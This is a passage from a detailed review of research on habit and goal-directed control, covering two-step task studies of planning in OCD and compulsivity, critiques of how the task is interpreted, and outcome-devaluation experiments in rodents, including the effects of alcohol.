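Daw and colleagues tested 17 healthy adults in a brain scanner. The players knew that each first option led mainly to one screen and that the chances of winning would drift, but they had to find out which option led where. As a group they showed both patterns clearly. Reward made them more likely to repeat a choice, but less so after rare transitions. The median w was 0.39, and the middle half of the players fell between 0.29 and 0.59.

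Brain scans from the task give some reason to doubt that the two systems are separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers associate with model-free prediction errors, also reflected model-based predictions, and did so more in people whose choices were more model-based. Daw and colleagues suggest that planning may help train the stored values, so that the brain can later repeat a planned choice without planning again. If so, a choice that looks model-free could be the result of an earlier plan.

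The players also did not become more habitual as the session went on. Daw and colleagues had expected this, because the drifting rewards should keep planning useful. (Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show, however, that planners earn no more than model-free learners in this task.) So w measures how someone learns a new problem and does not directly measure an old habit, such as a washing ritual performed for ten years.

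### Patients and matched controls

The first large clinical comparison used the same task, again with 201 trials. In *Disorders of compulsivity*, Voon, Derbyshire and colleagues (2014) tested five groups and compared each with three times as many healthy people of similar age and the same gender. The people with methamphetamine or alcohol dependence had stopped using the drug at least a week or two earlier.

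| Group | Number of people | Average w | Average w of matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCD | 32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Obesity with binge eating | 31 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Methamphetamine dependence | 22 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Alcohol dependence | 30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Obesity without binge eating | 31 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The first three groups had a significantly lower w than their controls, but the last two did not. The results for the two obese groups suggest that a lower w is linked to binge eating rather than body weight.

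The three differences are moderate, at about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient will have a lower w than a randomly chosen control 60% to 65% of the time. The groups overlap far too much to diagnose OCD from a score on this task.

In the earlier example of an action that stops being rewarded, an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 and w at 0.33 gives up the action after five unrewarded tries. With w at 0.24, it gives up after seven. In this model, the average difference between patients and controls therefore delays giving up by only two tries, which is far short of a compulsion that lasts for years.

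These figures are only illustrative, because w varies a lot between studies, and comparisons within a study mean more than the absolute values. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, people with alcohol use disorder had an average w of 0.63 on a two-step task, nearly twice the healthy average in the 2014 study.

A low w is also ambiguous. Because w is a share, it falls if someone plans less or relies more on stored values, and Voon and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which happened. The model separately estimates perseveration, the tendency to repeat first choices regardless of reward, and only the people who binged showed more of it than controls. The patients with OCD did not, which fits poorly with the view that compulsions are habits built by repetition alone.

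### Winning money and losing it

A larger sample gave a similar result for OCD. *Motivation and value influences in the relative balance* (Voon, Baek and colleagues, 2015) compared 48 patients with 96 healthy people and found an average w of 0.22 in the patients and 0.33 in the healthy group. Thirty of the patients had contributed to the earlier result, so this is not an independent replication.

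In a new version of the task, players tried to avoid losing money. Thirty of the patients and 53 controls played both versions. The patients again planned less than controls when they could win a coin, but showed no significant deficit when they could lose one. Their w was higher for losses than for gains, while the controls' barely changed.

This is hard to reconcile with a general failure of planning in OCD. Compulsions such as washing and checking are mostly attempts to prevent harm, so if weak planning caused them, that weakness should appear when people are trying to avoid a loss. Voon and colleagues suggest that the balance between planning and habit depends on how much an outcome matters to the person. They found that healthy people planned more for £5 than for £1. Perhaps the patients planned less for a pound because they cared less about winning it.

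Another possible explanation is that the patients improved with practice, since everyone played the winning version first. Voon and colleagues found no order effect, but they checked only in healthy people. The losing version also used pictures of lost coins, and patients may respond differently to those than to the contamination or fire they fear. In the shock experiment described earlier, patients did keep avoiding a shock that could no longer occur, but only after much more training.

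Medication could also account for part of the deficit. The 30 patients taking antidepressants, mostly drugs that act on serotonin, had an average w of 0.20 in the winning version, while the 17 who took none averaged 0.26. Only the medicated group differed significantly from controls. But a real difference could easily go undetected in a group of 17, and the medicated patients may have been more ill to begin with.

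When Voon and colleagues analyzed the two parts of w separately, the patients showed less model-based and more model-free learning for rewards. Patients with more severe compulsions tended to have higher model-free scores, though the correlation was modest (0.34) and came from an exploratory analysis.

Kasal, Besiroglu and colleagues (2021) found much less in *Fronto-striatal structures related with model-based control*, a later study of 32 patients, 27 of their healthy siblings and 31 unrelated controls. The regression showed no difference between the groups in either kind of learning. In the fitted model, w was lowest in patients, higher in siblings and highest in controls, as one would expect if the trait ran in families, but the direct comparison between patients and controls was not significant. The ordering was also no longer significant once Kasal and colleagues adjusted for thinking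 speed and working memory.

Response times did separate the groups. People usually hesitate when a rare transition takes them to an unexpected screen. Controls took 71 milliseconds longer after rare transitions than after common ones, siblings 106 and patients only 46. This suggests that the patients had a weaker grasp of which option led where. An effect of the size that Voon and colleagues found is easy to miss in a group of 30, so the lack of a clear difference in choices doesn't rule it out.

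### Compulsivity in the general population

If the deficit is tied to compulsivity rather than to OCD specifically, a diagnosis is a poor way to find it, because people with the same diagnosis differ and many have more than one diagnosis. In *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*, Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) therefore recruited members of the public through an online job site and measured their symptoms with questionnaires.

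In the first experiment, 548 people played the two-step task. Model-based learning was 14% lower for each additional standard deviation in OCD questionnaire score. This only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Neither depression nor anxiety showed such a link.

In the second experiment, 1,413 new participants completed nine questionnaires. People with more OCD symptoms again planned less, as did people with more symptoms of eating disorders, alcohol addiction or impulsivity. Depression, anxiety, social anxiety and apathy again showed no significant link with planning.

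Gillan and colleagues then looked for patterns in the answers to the 209 individual questions, without using the task results, and found three dimensions. One combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts and drew mainly on the questions about OCD, eating and alcohol. Each standard deviation increase on this dimension went with 17% less model-based learning, a stronger link than for any single questionnaire. The other two dimensions, anxious depression and social withdrawal, did not predict less model-based learning.

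In the online samples, no symptom score predicted model-free learning. The 2015 patient study did find more model-free learning in people with OCD, but its sample was far smaller. On balance, compulsive people seem to plan less, but not to learn more from past reward. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a recent review, likewise describes how weak planning may allow people to rely more on habit, even if their habits are no stronger than usual.

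### How small the effect is

The 17% drop is small compared with the differences between people. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (Fox, Teckentrup and colleagues, 2025) pooled five datasets in which 4,990 people had done a planning task, including the 1,413 from 2016. The compulsive dimension explained a little over 1% of the variation in planning (Cohen's f² = 0.014) once age, gender and education or IQ were taken into account.

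That corresponds to a correlation of roughly −0.12. If you picked two people at random, the more compulsive one would be the weaker planner about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The link might be this weak because researchers had defined compulsivity badly. Fox and colleagues tested this by generating 7,665 alternative dimensions from different combinations of the nine questionnaires. The original dimension ranked ninth, and the best was hardly better. They also used a method that weighted each question specifically to predict planning. In new data, this method reached an f² of 0.015, compared with 0.011 for the original dimension.

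So the compulsive dimension predicts planning about as well as any measure drawn from these questions could. Either compulsivity and planning are only weakly related, or the task and the questionnaires measure them too imprecisely to show a stronger connection. The task, at least, may well be imprecise, because each person gets only a small number of rare trials.

The evidence on alcohol is the least consistent. Alcohol symptoms were associated with weaker planning in the online sample, but the abstinent patients in the 2014 study planned about as much as their controls. Patients who had been abstinent longer had a higher w. Planning might recover after someone stops drinking, or better planners might be more likely to stay abstinent. In the study where people with alcohol use disorder averaged 0.63, the severity of the disorder was unrelated to w.

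### Planning when it pays

Someone might have a low w on the two-step task because they plan poorly, or because they can plan but don't when it would help. The second explanation is a fault in arbitration. Ruan, Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Impairment of arbitration between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, tried to test for it with a task in which the value of planning changes.

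Players made two choices in a row to reach a coloured coin. On some trials only one colour counted, and the game announced which at the start. A red coin that had just earned 20 points could be worthless on the next trial, so players did better if they knew which choices led to which colour. On other trials every colour counted, and players could do well enough by repeating whatever had worked. The trials where only one colour counted are closer to a change of goal than anything in the two-step task.

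Ruan and colleagues tested 30 patients with OCD and 120 healthy people. They compared the patients with the quarter of the healthy group that had the most OCD symptoms and the quarter that had the fewest. They fitted a planner and a model-free learner separately to each person's choices, then labelled each choice by which one predicted it better.

When only one colour counted, the planner was the better predictor of 53% of the patients' choices, compared with 62% in the high-symptom group and 64% in the low-symptom group. The patients also won fewer coins, averaging 9.2 per trial against 11.2 and 11.9. When every colour counted, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they planned, but the patients' label changed from one trial to the next 51% of the time, compared with 49% in the healthy high-symptom group and 44% in the low-symptom group.

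Ruan and colleagues conclude that arbitration is impaired in OCD. The results fit that idea but don't establish it. A person who is bad at planning would also plan less on the trials that call for it. Assigning the two labels by coin toss would produce a switch on half of all trials, which is close to the patients' rate. The patients may have been making noisier choices, and they won fewer coins in both conditions. All of them were taking medication, and the study did not control for IQ or working memory.

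A follow-up, *Disorders of compulsivity* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), compared these same patients with 19 people with alcohol use disorder and 20 with depression, each group with its own controls. The people with alcohol use disorder also planned less than controls when only one colour counted (51% of choices against 58%), while those with depression did not differ from controls on these trials. Only the patients with OCD switched significantly more often. These results support a link between compulsivity and less planning when planning is useful, but the evidence for faulty arbitration still comes from the same 30 patients.

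### What the correlations cannot show about cause

None of these studies changed how much people planned and then checked whether they became more compulsive. Weak planning might lead to compulsions, but the influence could also run the other way. Someone fighting off intrusive thoughts has less attention for working out which option leads to which screen, and distraction is known to reduce planning in healthy people.

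Something else could also cause both compulsivity and weaker planning. Gillan and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and IQ, but not for working memory, which made a difference in the study of siblings. Adjusting for working memory would not settle the matter either, because planning uses it, so the adjustment would also remove some of the differences in planning.

The task may also partly measure how much effort people are willing to make. In the online sample, people who agreed with statements such as "I do not like puzzles" planned less. These statements were not part of the compulsive dimension, so they can't explain its link with planning.

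Older people in the online samples planned less than younger ones, yet reported fewer symptoms on all nine questionnaires. If weak planning were enough to make people compulsive, the older participants should have had more symptoms. Gillan and colleagues suggest that several processes contribute to the planning score and that only some of them are related to compulsivity.

It is also hard to draw conclusions about individual patients from a general-population sample. Gillan and colleagues did not screen their participants for psychiatric disorders, and a high questionnaire score is not a diagnosis. They did find a link in the same direction among the quarter of people with the highest scores on each questionnaire, but these analyses had far fewer participants, and only five of the nine were significant. Even a reliable correlation across thousands of people would not show that a particular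 person keeps washing because their planning has failed.

According to Fox and colleagues, planning does not improve when treatment succeeds, which counts against the idea that symptoms temporarily suppress it. They suggest that weak planning is a lasting trait that makes some people vulnerable to compulsive disorders. But weak planning cannot be enough to keep a compulsion going, because people can recover from compulsions while their planning stays as weak as before.

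To find out whether weaker planning contributes to compulsion, researchers would need to follow people over time or change their planning directly. *Using smartphones to optimise and scale-up the assessment of model-based planning* treats the causal question as open and proposes testing large numbers of people repeatedly on their phones. Unlike a single session, repeated tests could show whether a person's planning weakens before their compulsions get worse.

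## Does the two-step task detect model-free control?

The clinical findings depend on interpreting the scores correctly. People can look partly model-free when they are planning with a mistaken idea of the game, or look like planners when they are following a simple learned rule.

### Planning with the wrong model

Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argue that most people plan in this task but that many misunderstand it. Their blog post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that some of their participants had reacted to rewards in a way that neither model-free nor model-based control could explain. Suspecting confusion, they replaced the abstract symbols and percentages with a story, an idea they took from a version of the task for children. They expected this to help people understand the task, but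 were surprised when the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

A 2018 poster by Feher da Silva and Hare, with almost the same title, gives figures for two such stories. Twenty-one people played a game about magic carpets, and another 24 played one about spaceships. Each story gave a reason for the rare transitions, but the probabilities were those of the original task. The median w was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a later one with 206 people. The difference is very large, but the stories may not explain all of it, because these were separate studies with different participants.

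A w of 0.79 seems to leave some room for stored values. Feher da Silva and Hare think even this remainder comes from mistaken planning. In the spaceship game, different opening pictures could have the same meaning. A model-free learner attaches value to the picture it chose, so a reward should affect its next choice less when the pictures change. But the players responded to reward about equally whether or not the pictures changed.

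Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners with wrong models. One kind learned quickly from common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly from rare ones (0.2), as a person might if they dismissed rare transitions as flukes. The table applies those rates to the simplified example from the previous section, where all values start at 0.5 and β is 5, and shows how often each planner repeats its first choice.

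| Previous trial | Planner that learns equally from both | Planner that discounts rare transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 69% | 69% |
| Rare transition, reward | 31% | 45% |
| Common transition, no reward | 31% | 31% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 69% | 55% |

If we average over the two kinds of transition, the first planner repeats its choice half the time whether or not it was rewarded. The second repeats its choice 57% of the time after a reward and 43% after no reward. In a regression, that gap would show up as model-free learning, even though this agent stores no values for its first choice.

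Another simulated planner used a model in which choosing one of the two opening options halved the value of whatever came next. The usual analyses misclassified both kinds of planner as hybrids of model-based and model-free control.

### Learning the game without instructions

If wrong models come from misunderstood instructions, it helps to know what people do when they have had no instructions. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, with 109 healthy volunteers, 46 people with OCD and 49 with mood or anxiety disorders. The last group helped to show whether medication or general distress explained any deficit in OCD.

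Their game was simpler than the original, and nobody told the players how it worked. The player pressed the up or down arrow, and a circle then lit up on the left or right. Pressing the matching arrow sometimes earned a coin. One opening choice led to the left circle on 80% of trials, and the other led to the right circle equally often. For a while one side paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and then the odds could swap. In some stretches both sides paid 40% of the time.

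Forty-two of the healthy volunteers played a version in which the transitions also changed, which was too complicated for most of them. The other 67 played the version described here. During the first 300 trials, they tended to repeat whatever had just earned a coin, with no clear difference between common and rare transitions. After 900 trials, only 10 of the 67 individually showed significant signs of planning.

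Impatience doesn't seem to explain this. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues gave 20 more volunteers a version with built-in delays, and only three were planning after 450 trials.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues see these results as evidence that model-free control is real. Rewards affected people's choices from the start, and it is unlikely that everyone had already formed a wrong model of the task that happened to produce this pattern. The planners that Feher da Silva and Hare simulated also responded strongly to the difference between common and rare transitions, unlike these players in their first session. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also fitted three kinds of planner with wrong beliefs to the data, and all three fit worse than the standard models.

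These are good arguments about the early trials of an unfamiliar game. But Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues accept that some players may have used a wrong model later on, and that their results provide little direct evidence about the original task, where people get instructions first. A player could also repeat a winning choice just by remembering the last trial, without a stored value that builds up over many trials.

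The players did know something about the transitions, but they didn't use it when they made their first choice. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key in 399 milliseconds on average after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, because they were getting ready for the usual side.

### What an explanation changed

After the third session, Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues explained the game to all the patients and some of the healthy volunteers. Everyone then played another 300 trials. The table includes only people who were not planning by the end of the third session.

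| Group | Not planning after 900 trials | Planning in the next session |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with explanation | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Healthy, without explanation | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| OCD, with explanation | 41 | 15 (37%) |
| Mood or anxiety disorder, with explanation | 37 | 25 (68%) |

An explanation therefore had a much larger effect than 900 trials of practice. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* tested the effect of training on that balance, and suggests that practice may not have much effect in the standard task either.

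People with OCD learned less from experience. Over the first three sessions, healthy volunteers' choices came to depend more on the transitions, but the OCD group's choices did not, and the difference was significant. The group with mood or anxiety disorders did not differ significantly from the healthy group, so the problem may be specific to OCD.

After the explanation, the OCD group's planning increased about as much as the healthy group's. The regression score rose by 0.88 in people with OCD and 1.07 in healthy volunteers, and the model-based weight in the fitted model rose by 1.22 and 1.17. (This weight is measured on its own scale and can exceed 1, unlike w.)

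The share of people who started planning differed more between groups than the average gains did. The gap between 37% and 51% could easily be chance, but the gap between 37% and 68% probably isn't (p is about 0.006 on a simple test of the two proportions). The average gains show that people with OCD can use an explanation, but perhaps a smaller share of them become clear planners than of people with other disorders.

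In the original task, patients with OCD plan less than controls even with instructions. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues suggest several reasons for their different result. Their game has no second choice, so there is less to keep in mind, and each option stays in the same place on the screen. The players had also played 900 trials before they heard the explanation, which may have made it easier to understand and remember. Their result suggests that people with OCD can plan when they know how a simple situation works, but have more trouble working this out for themselves.

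### Habits that look like planning

The two-step task can also misclassify agents as planners when they never consider the consequences of their actions. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated such agents in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*

One of these agents treats the last trial as a cue. In the original task, where option A usually leads to pink and option B to blue, it learns four responses:

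- after a reward on pink, choose A;
- after no reward on pink, choose B;
- after a reward on blue, choose B;
- after no reward on blue, choose A.

Suppose the agent chooses A, lands on blue through a rare transition and wins. It now chooses B, as a planner would, but only because it is following a rule that has led to reward before. Akam and colleagues describe this strategy as essentially a stimulus-response habit.

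Researchers can distinguish this agent from a planner by testing how trials before the last one affect its choices. A planner's choices depend on several recent trials, with older ones counting for less, whereas this agent responds only to the last trial.

A more sophisticated agent is harder to distinguish from a planner. It uses its recent wins and losses to estimate which screen currently offers the better chance of winning, and follows a fixed rule of choosing A if pink is better and B if blue is. Its choices look very similar to a planner's even when researchers examine many past trials. Researchers can tell the two apart by fitting models of both strategies to the data, but only if they think to include the agent's strategy.

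If A began to lead mainly to blue, a planner who was told of the change could adjust at once, but an agent with fixed responses would keep choosing A to get to pink until it learned new responses.

Akam and colleagues made a simpler version of the task, with clearer odds, to make planning more worthwhile, but this created a different problem because a purely model-free learner now appeared to plan too. In the original task, their best planner and their best model-free learner both won on about 56% of trials. In the simpler version, the planner won on 64.9% and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

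This happened because of the learner's preferences before each trial. An option it strongly prefers is usually the better one, and choosing the better option makes rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones more likely. The learner tends to repeat its choice after these trials because its preference was already strong, but the repetition looks like planning. Adding a regression term for whether the choice was the better option removed this error. The effect was tiny in the original task, so it does not undermine the clinical studies.

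The game that Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues used is very similar to this simpler version, so some of the people who seemed to start planning after the explanation may have just been tracking which side was giving rewards and pressing the arrow that went with it. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the standard planning model fitted an agent that does this better than the model-free models did. The explanation clearly changed how people played, but the simulations make it less certain that they were all planning.

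### Repeating and exploring

The standard hybrid model also leaves out other reasons for making a choice. It includes a tendency to repeat the last choice but not older ones, and it assumes that people choose only to win. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task* (Brands, Mathar and Peters, 2025) adds longer-lasting perseveration and a bonus for exploring.

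The bonus depends on how long ago the player last tried each option on the second screens. Suppose the player's last four choices there were the two blue options, followed by the two pink ones. Each option gets a count of how many others the player has tried since, which gives 2 and 3 for the blue options and 0 and 1 for the pink. The totals are 5 for blue and 1 for pink. Weighting these by the transition probabilities gives

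bonus for A = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2

bonus for B = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8

so the player has a reason to choose B and see what blue is paying, whatever happened on the last trial. (The model also estimates how much weight each person gives to this bonus.)

Brands and colleagues tested their models on 39 healthy men and on 100 people from the first of the online experiments on compulsivity. A model with both additions fit best in each dataset. A model with only the longer-lasting perseveration described the data about equally well, so the case for exploration is weaker, though people consistently leaned towards options they had not tried recently.

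A model without these terms can only count a switch made out of curiosity as a response to reward or as randomness. This could distort someone's planning score, but correcting it wouldn't necessarily remove the link between planning and compulsivity.

Longer-lasting perseveration also resembles the repetition-based habits described earlier. Brands and colleagues suggest that it may resemble everyday habits more than a tendency to repeat only the last choice does. So perseveration may be a better place than w to look for habits in two-step data.

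Even perseveration is not always habitual. In Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment, healthy volunteers repeated their choices more after the explanation. They had just heard that the odds swapped only occasionally, so it made sense to stick with a choice after an unlucky trial. Those whose perseveration rose most also tended to reduce it most later in each block, when a swap was becoming more likely. A fixed habit would not produce that pattern. The people with OCD increased their perseveration significantly less than the healthy volunteers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they repeat themselves more in general.

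### What compulsive people know about the transitions

If compulsive people score lower because they have a poor model of the game, they should be less surprised by rare transitions. Seow, Benoit and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Planning Deficits in Compulsivity Are Linked to Faulty Neural Representations*, tested this by using EEG to record the brain activity of 192 people during the two-step task. All of them had completed a tutorial and answered three questions about the rules, and the experimenter explained the main points again to anyone who made a mistake.

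A rare transition slows people down and weakens a brain rhythm called alpha. Both effects were larger in people who planned more and smaller in people who scored higher on the compulsive dimension. Seow and colleagues also found the link between compulsivity and less slowing in the existing data from 1,413 online participants, so that part of the result is fairly secure.

Seow and colleagues also considered whether compulsive people know the transitions but don't make the effort to use them. Theta, another brain rhythm, is an established marker of cognitive control, and it was weaker in compulsive people when they made their first choice. But theta was less closely related to planning than the responses to rare transitions were. They conclude that a poor model explains at least part of the deficit, though difficulty using the model may also contribute.

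The evidence from patients is mixed. The small study of patients and their siblings found less slowing after rare transitions in patients with OCD. In Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' game, people with OCD slowed about as much as healthy volunteers, even though their choices made less use of the transitions. Slowing is an imperfect measure of what someone knows because it partly reflects which key they were ready to press, and people can learn which key to prepare before this learning affects their decisions.

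These results also don't show whether the lack of planning or the inattention to the transitions came first. A player who doesn't plan has little reason to care where each option leads, so may pay less attention to the transitions.

### Planning problems that the task missed

A good test of planning should detect a deficit in people known to plan badly. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, disrupts tasks such as organising a series of errands. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues gave the two-step task to 30 people with this damage, 19 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 20 healthy people (*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, 2025). They found little sign of planning in any group, and no difference between the groups.

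They later tested people on Four-in-a-Row, a board game in which two players each try to get four pieces in a line. Ten of the people with ventromedial damage played 40 games each against computer opponents. They played worse than both 8 people with other brain damage and 30 healthy people. Judging from a model of their moves, they seemed to look fewer moves ahead and overlook important patterns on the board more often.

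Ten patients is a small group, and the two-step players were mostly in their fifties and sixties, when people tend to plan less on this task. But if healthy people hardly plan, patients can hardly score lower, so finding no deficit on the two-step task is weak evidence that someone can plan normally. Four-in-a-Row gives people more reason to plan and can show where their planning goes wrong, but it was not designed to measure habits.

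### Two players with the same score

Suppose two players both have a w of 0.3. The first repeats whatever earned coins before. The second plans every choice but dismisses rare transitions as flukes. An experimenter then tells them that coins from the blue screen are now worthless. The first player's stored values don't change, so this player may keep choosing the option that leads there. The second player knows where each option usually leads and can avoid blue at once. A third player, who always chooses B after a win on blue, might have a much higher w and still keep returning to the blue screen.

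So a low w may indicate a poor model of the game rather than a strong habit, and a high w does not guarantee that someone will stop when an outcome loses its value. There is evidence that compulsive people learn less about the transitions and that an explanation can help, so for them a poor model is at least as plausible as a strong habit.

The two-step task cannot show whether an agent acts from habit, because a coin is worth the same on the last trial as on the first. A direct test of habit has to devalue the outcome.

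## Devaluation experiments in animals and people

The first psychologists who tried outcome devaluation on lever-pressing rats found that it did not reduce pressing. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) lists three such studies from 1974 to 1980. On that evidence, rats seemed to press the lever without thinking of the food.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, got a different result. Their hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food, either sugar or grain pellets, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then used illness to give some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again but got no food for it, those with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the others.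 Illness alone can't explain this difference, because every rat had been ill. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that the effect depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once they disliked it, but rats that had earned it with 500 presses kept pressing. This is the main evidence for the idea that practice turns actions into habits. Other laboratories have since had mixed results, and in some experiments rats stayed sensitive to the food's value however long they trained.

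Longer training also gives a rat more experience of the food, which could matter as much as the pressing. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press while hungry and were tested when no longer hungry. They pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets when not hungry and so could learn that the food was now worth less to them. After long training, even this experience did not reduce their pressing. A second experiment traced this to the extra pellets the rats had eaten while hungry. An overtrained rat may therefore keep pressing partly because it still values the food.

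### Why the timing of rewards matters

The rats in the early failed studies had worked on interval schedules, while those of Adams and Dickinson worked on a ratio schedule. On a ratio schedule, every press has the same chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press delivers it. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* compares a ratio schedule to playing a slot machine and an interval schedule to checking a mailbox.

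The two schedules are hard to compare fairly because animals usually earn different amounts on them. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, mice earned 0.67 rewards a minute on an interval schedule and only 0.12 on a ratio schedule. Anthony Dickinson and colleagues addressed this in 1983 by matching rats across the schedules, first on the chance that a lever press would earn food and then on the rate at which food arrived. Both times, devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats on the ratio schedule but not in those on the interval schedule.

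Interval schedules reward waiting, which may be part of the reason but can't be all of it. If food has a 1 in 30 chance of becoming available each second, a press one second after the last one earns food about 3% of the time, and a press after 30 seconds earns it about 64% of the time. Yutaka Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on two levers that earned different foods, both on interval schedules. These rats stayed sensitive to devaluation, even when only one lever was present at the test. Rats trained on one lever with a matching schedule became insensitive, although the schedule rewarded waiting in both groups.

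Perez and Dickinson think that what matters is how closely the rate of reward follows the rate of pressing. They describe the two schedules with these equations:

ratio: rewards per minute = n × presses per minute

interval: rewards per minute = presses per minute / (t × presses per minute + a)

Here n is the chance that a press delivers food, t is the average wait for food in minutes, and a is a constant that varies with the experiment. Suppose a rat doubles its rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute. If one press in 20 delivers food, its rewards double from 1 to 2 a minute. On an interval schedule with t at 0.5 and a at 1, they rise only from about 1.8 to 1.9 a minute. A rat on the interval schedule therefore has little evidence that its pressing affects how much food it gets.

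People seem to draw similar conclusions. In a fictional investment game that Perez and Dickinson describe, players judged pressing a key to be more effective on a ratio schedule than on an interval schedule, even when the rewards matched.

In Perez and Dickinson's theory, the rat remembers several recent stretches of time and compares the number of presses in each with the number of rewards. The correlation between presses and rewards sets the strength of goal-directed control. Once the rat presses at a steady rate, the number of presses varies little from one stretch to the next, so the correlation it experiences falls. This would explain why long training can produce a habit.

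The tendency to press is the sum of goal-directed strength and habit strength. Habit strength changes after each press:

after a reward: change = α × (1 − total strength)

after no reward: change = −α′ × total strength

The learning rate α is larger than α′, because most presses go unrewarded and the habit would otherwise fade. When goal-directed strength falls, the total also falls, so each reward adds more to the habit. Unlike the repetition-based habit described earlier, this one needs reward to grow. But it contains no information about what the reward was, so devaluing the food doesn't change it.

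### Predictable rewards

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes experiments that are hard to explain by correlation alone. Rats could earn food by pressing a lever only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, they still pressed less when the food lost its value. Rats that can press at any time may form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses.

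On that schedule, about half of the tones passed without food. Bouton and colleagues then compared it with a version in which rats could earn food during every tone, keeping the total number of rewarded presses the same. Only the rats that could expect food during every tone formed a habit. Pressing and food were correlated at least as strongly for these rats, so a theory based only on that correlation should not predict more habit in them.

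Bouton suggests that animals attend less to what they are doing once the reward is certain. The cue also matters. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, two groups of rats had to press a lever five times for each reward. In one group, the lever slid into the box at the start of each trial, and the rats soon became insensitive to the value of sugar water. In the other group, the lever was always available, and the ten rats remained sensitive after 5, 22 and 43 sessions. Bouton and colleagues found that rats cued by the lever's arrival formed a habit even when only half the trials were rewarded.

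Slot machines pay on a ratio schedule and their payouts are uncertain, so both theories predict that playing them will stay goal-directed. Yet Giannone and colleagues cite slot machines as a clear case of uncertainty promoting habit. Persistent gambling doesn't settle the question, because a gambler may keep playing in the hope of winning.

Training with more than one outcome seems to preserve goal-directed control. The rats in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* learned about several outcomes on different interval schedules and remained sensitive to devaluation after many rewards. Most everyday settings offer multiple actions and outcomes, so experiments with a single lever may overstate how easily habits form.

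### Alcohol in rats and mice

In a 2012 study, Laura Corbit, Hong Nie and Patricia Janak trained rats to press a lever for alcohol, then devalued the alcohol by letting the rats drink their fill before a test. After two weeks of training, devaluation made the rats press less, but after four weeks it had less effect. Rats trained to press for sucrose were still sensitive to devaluation after eight weeks, unless they also had alcohol to drink in their home cages. Alcohol therefore seemed to make pressing for sucrose more habitual too.

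The experimenters also temporarily inactivated parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Inactivating the dorsomedial striatum, nearer the middle, made rats insensitive to the alcohol's value after only short training. Inactivating the dorsolateral striatum, towards the side, made long-trained rats sensitive to it again, so they must still have known what the lever produced.

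In a follow-up study, *Habitual responding for alcohol depends upon both AMPA and D2 receptor signaling*, Corbit, Nie and Janak (2014) looked for the signals involved. After eight weeks of training, rats received an infusion of either salt water or a drug into the dorsolateral striatum just before the test. After the salt water infusion, they pressed about equally whether they had just drunk alcohol or sugar water. Low doses of two drugs, one that blocks AMPA glutamate receptors and one that blocks D2 dopamine receptors, each made them press less after drinking alcohol. The experiments used only 11 and 12 rats, but each rat was tested under every condition.

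Devaluing alcohol by letting rats drink their fill also makes them somewhat drunk, which could itself impair goal-directed control. Giannone and colleagues list an experiment in which a single dose of alcohol made mice insensitive to devaluation. But drunkenness can't fully explain Corbit and colleagues' results, because after two weeks of training, rats that drank alcohol before the test were still sensitive to devaluation. The long-trained rats also drank less when offered more alcohol, so a failure to get full doesn't explain their insensitivity either.

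These rats worked on a ratio schedule, which normally helps keep behaviour goal-directed. A mouse experiment shows more directly that alcohol can remove this effect. Mice that had breathed alcohol vapour for four weeks became insensitive to devaluation on both ratio and interval schedules, whereas mice without alcohol became insensitive only on the interval schedule. Increasing activity in cells running from the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to the striatum made the mice sensitive again.

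There is similar evidence for cocaine. According to *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, cocaine seeking depends at first on a network that includes the dorsomedial striatum, but the dorsolateral striatum becomes more important after prolonged use.

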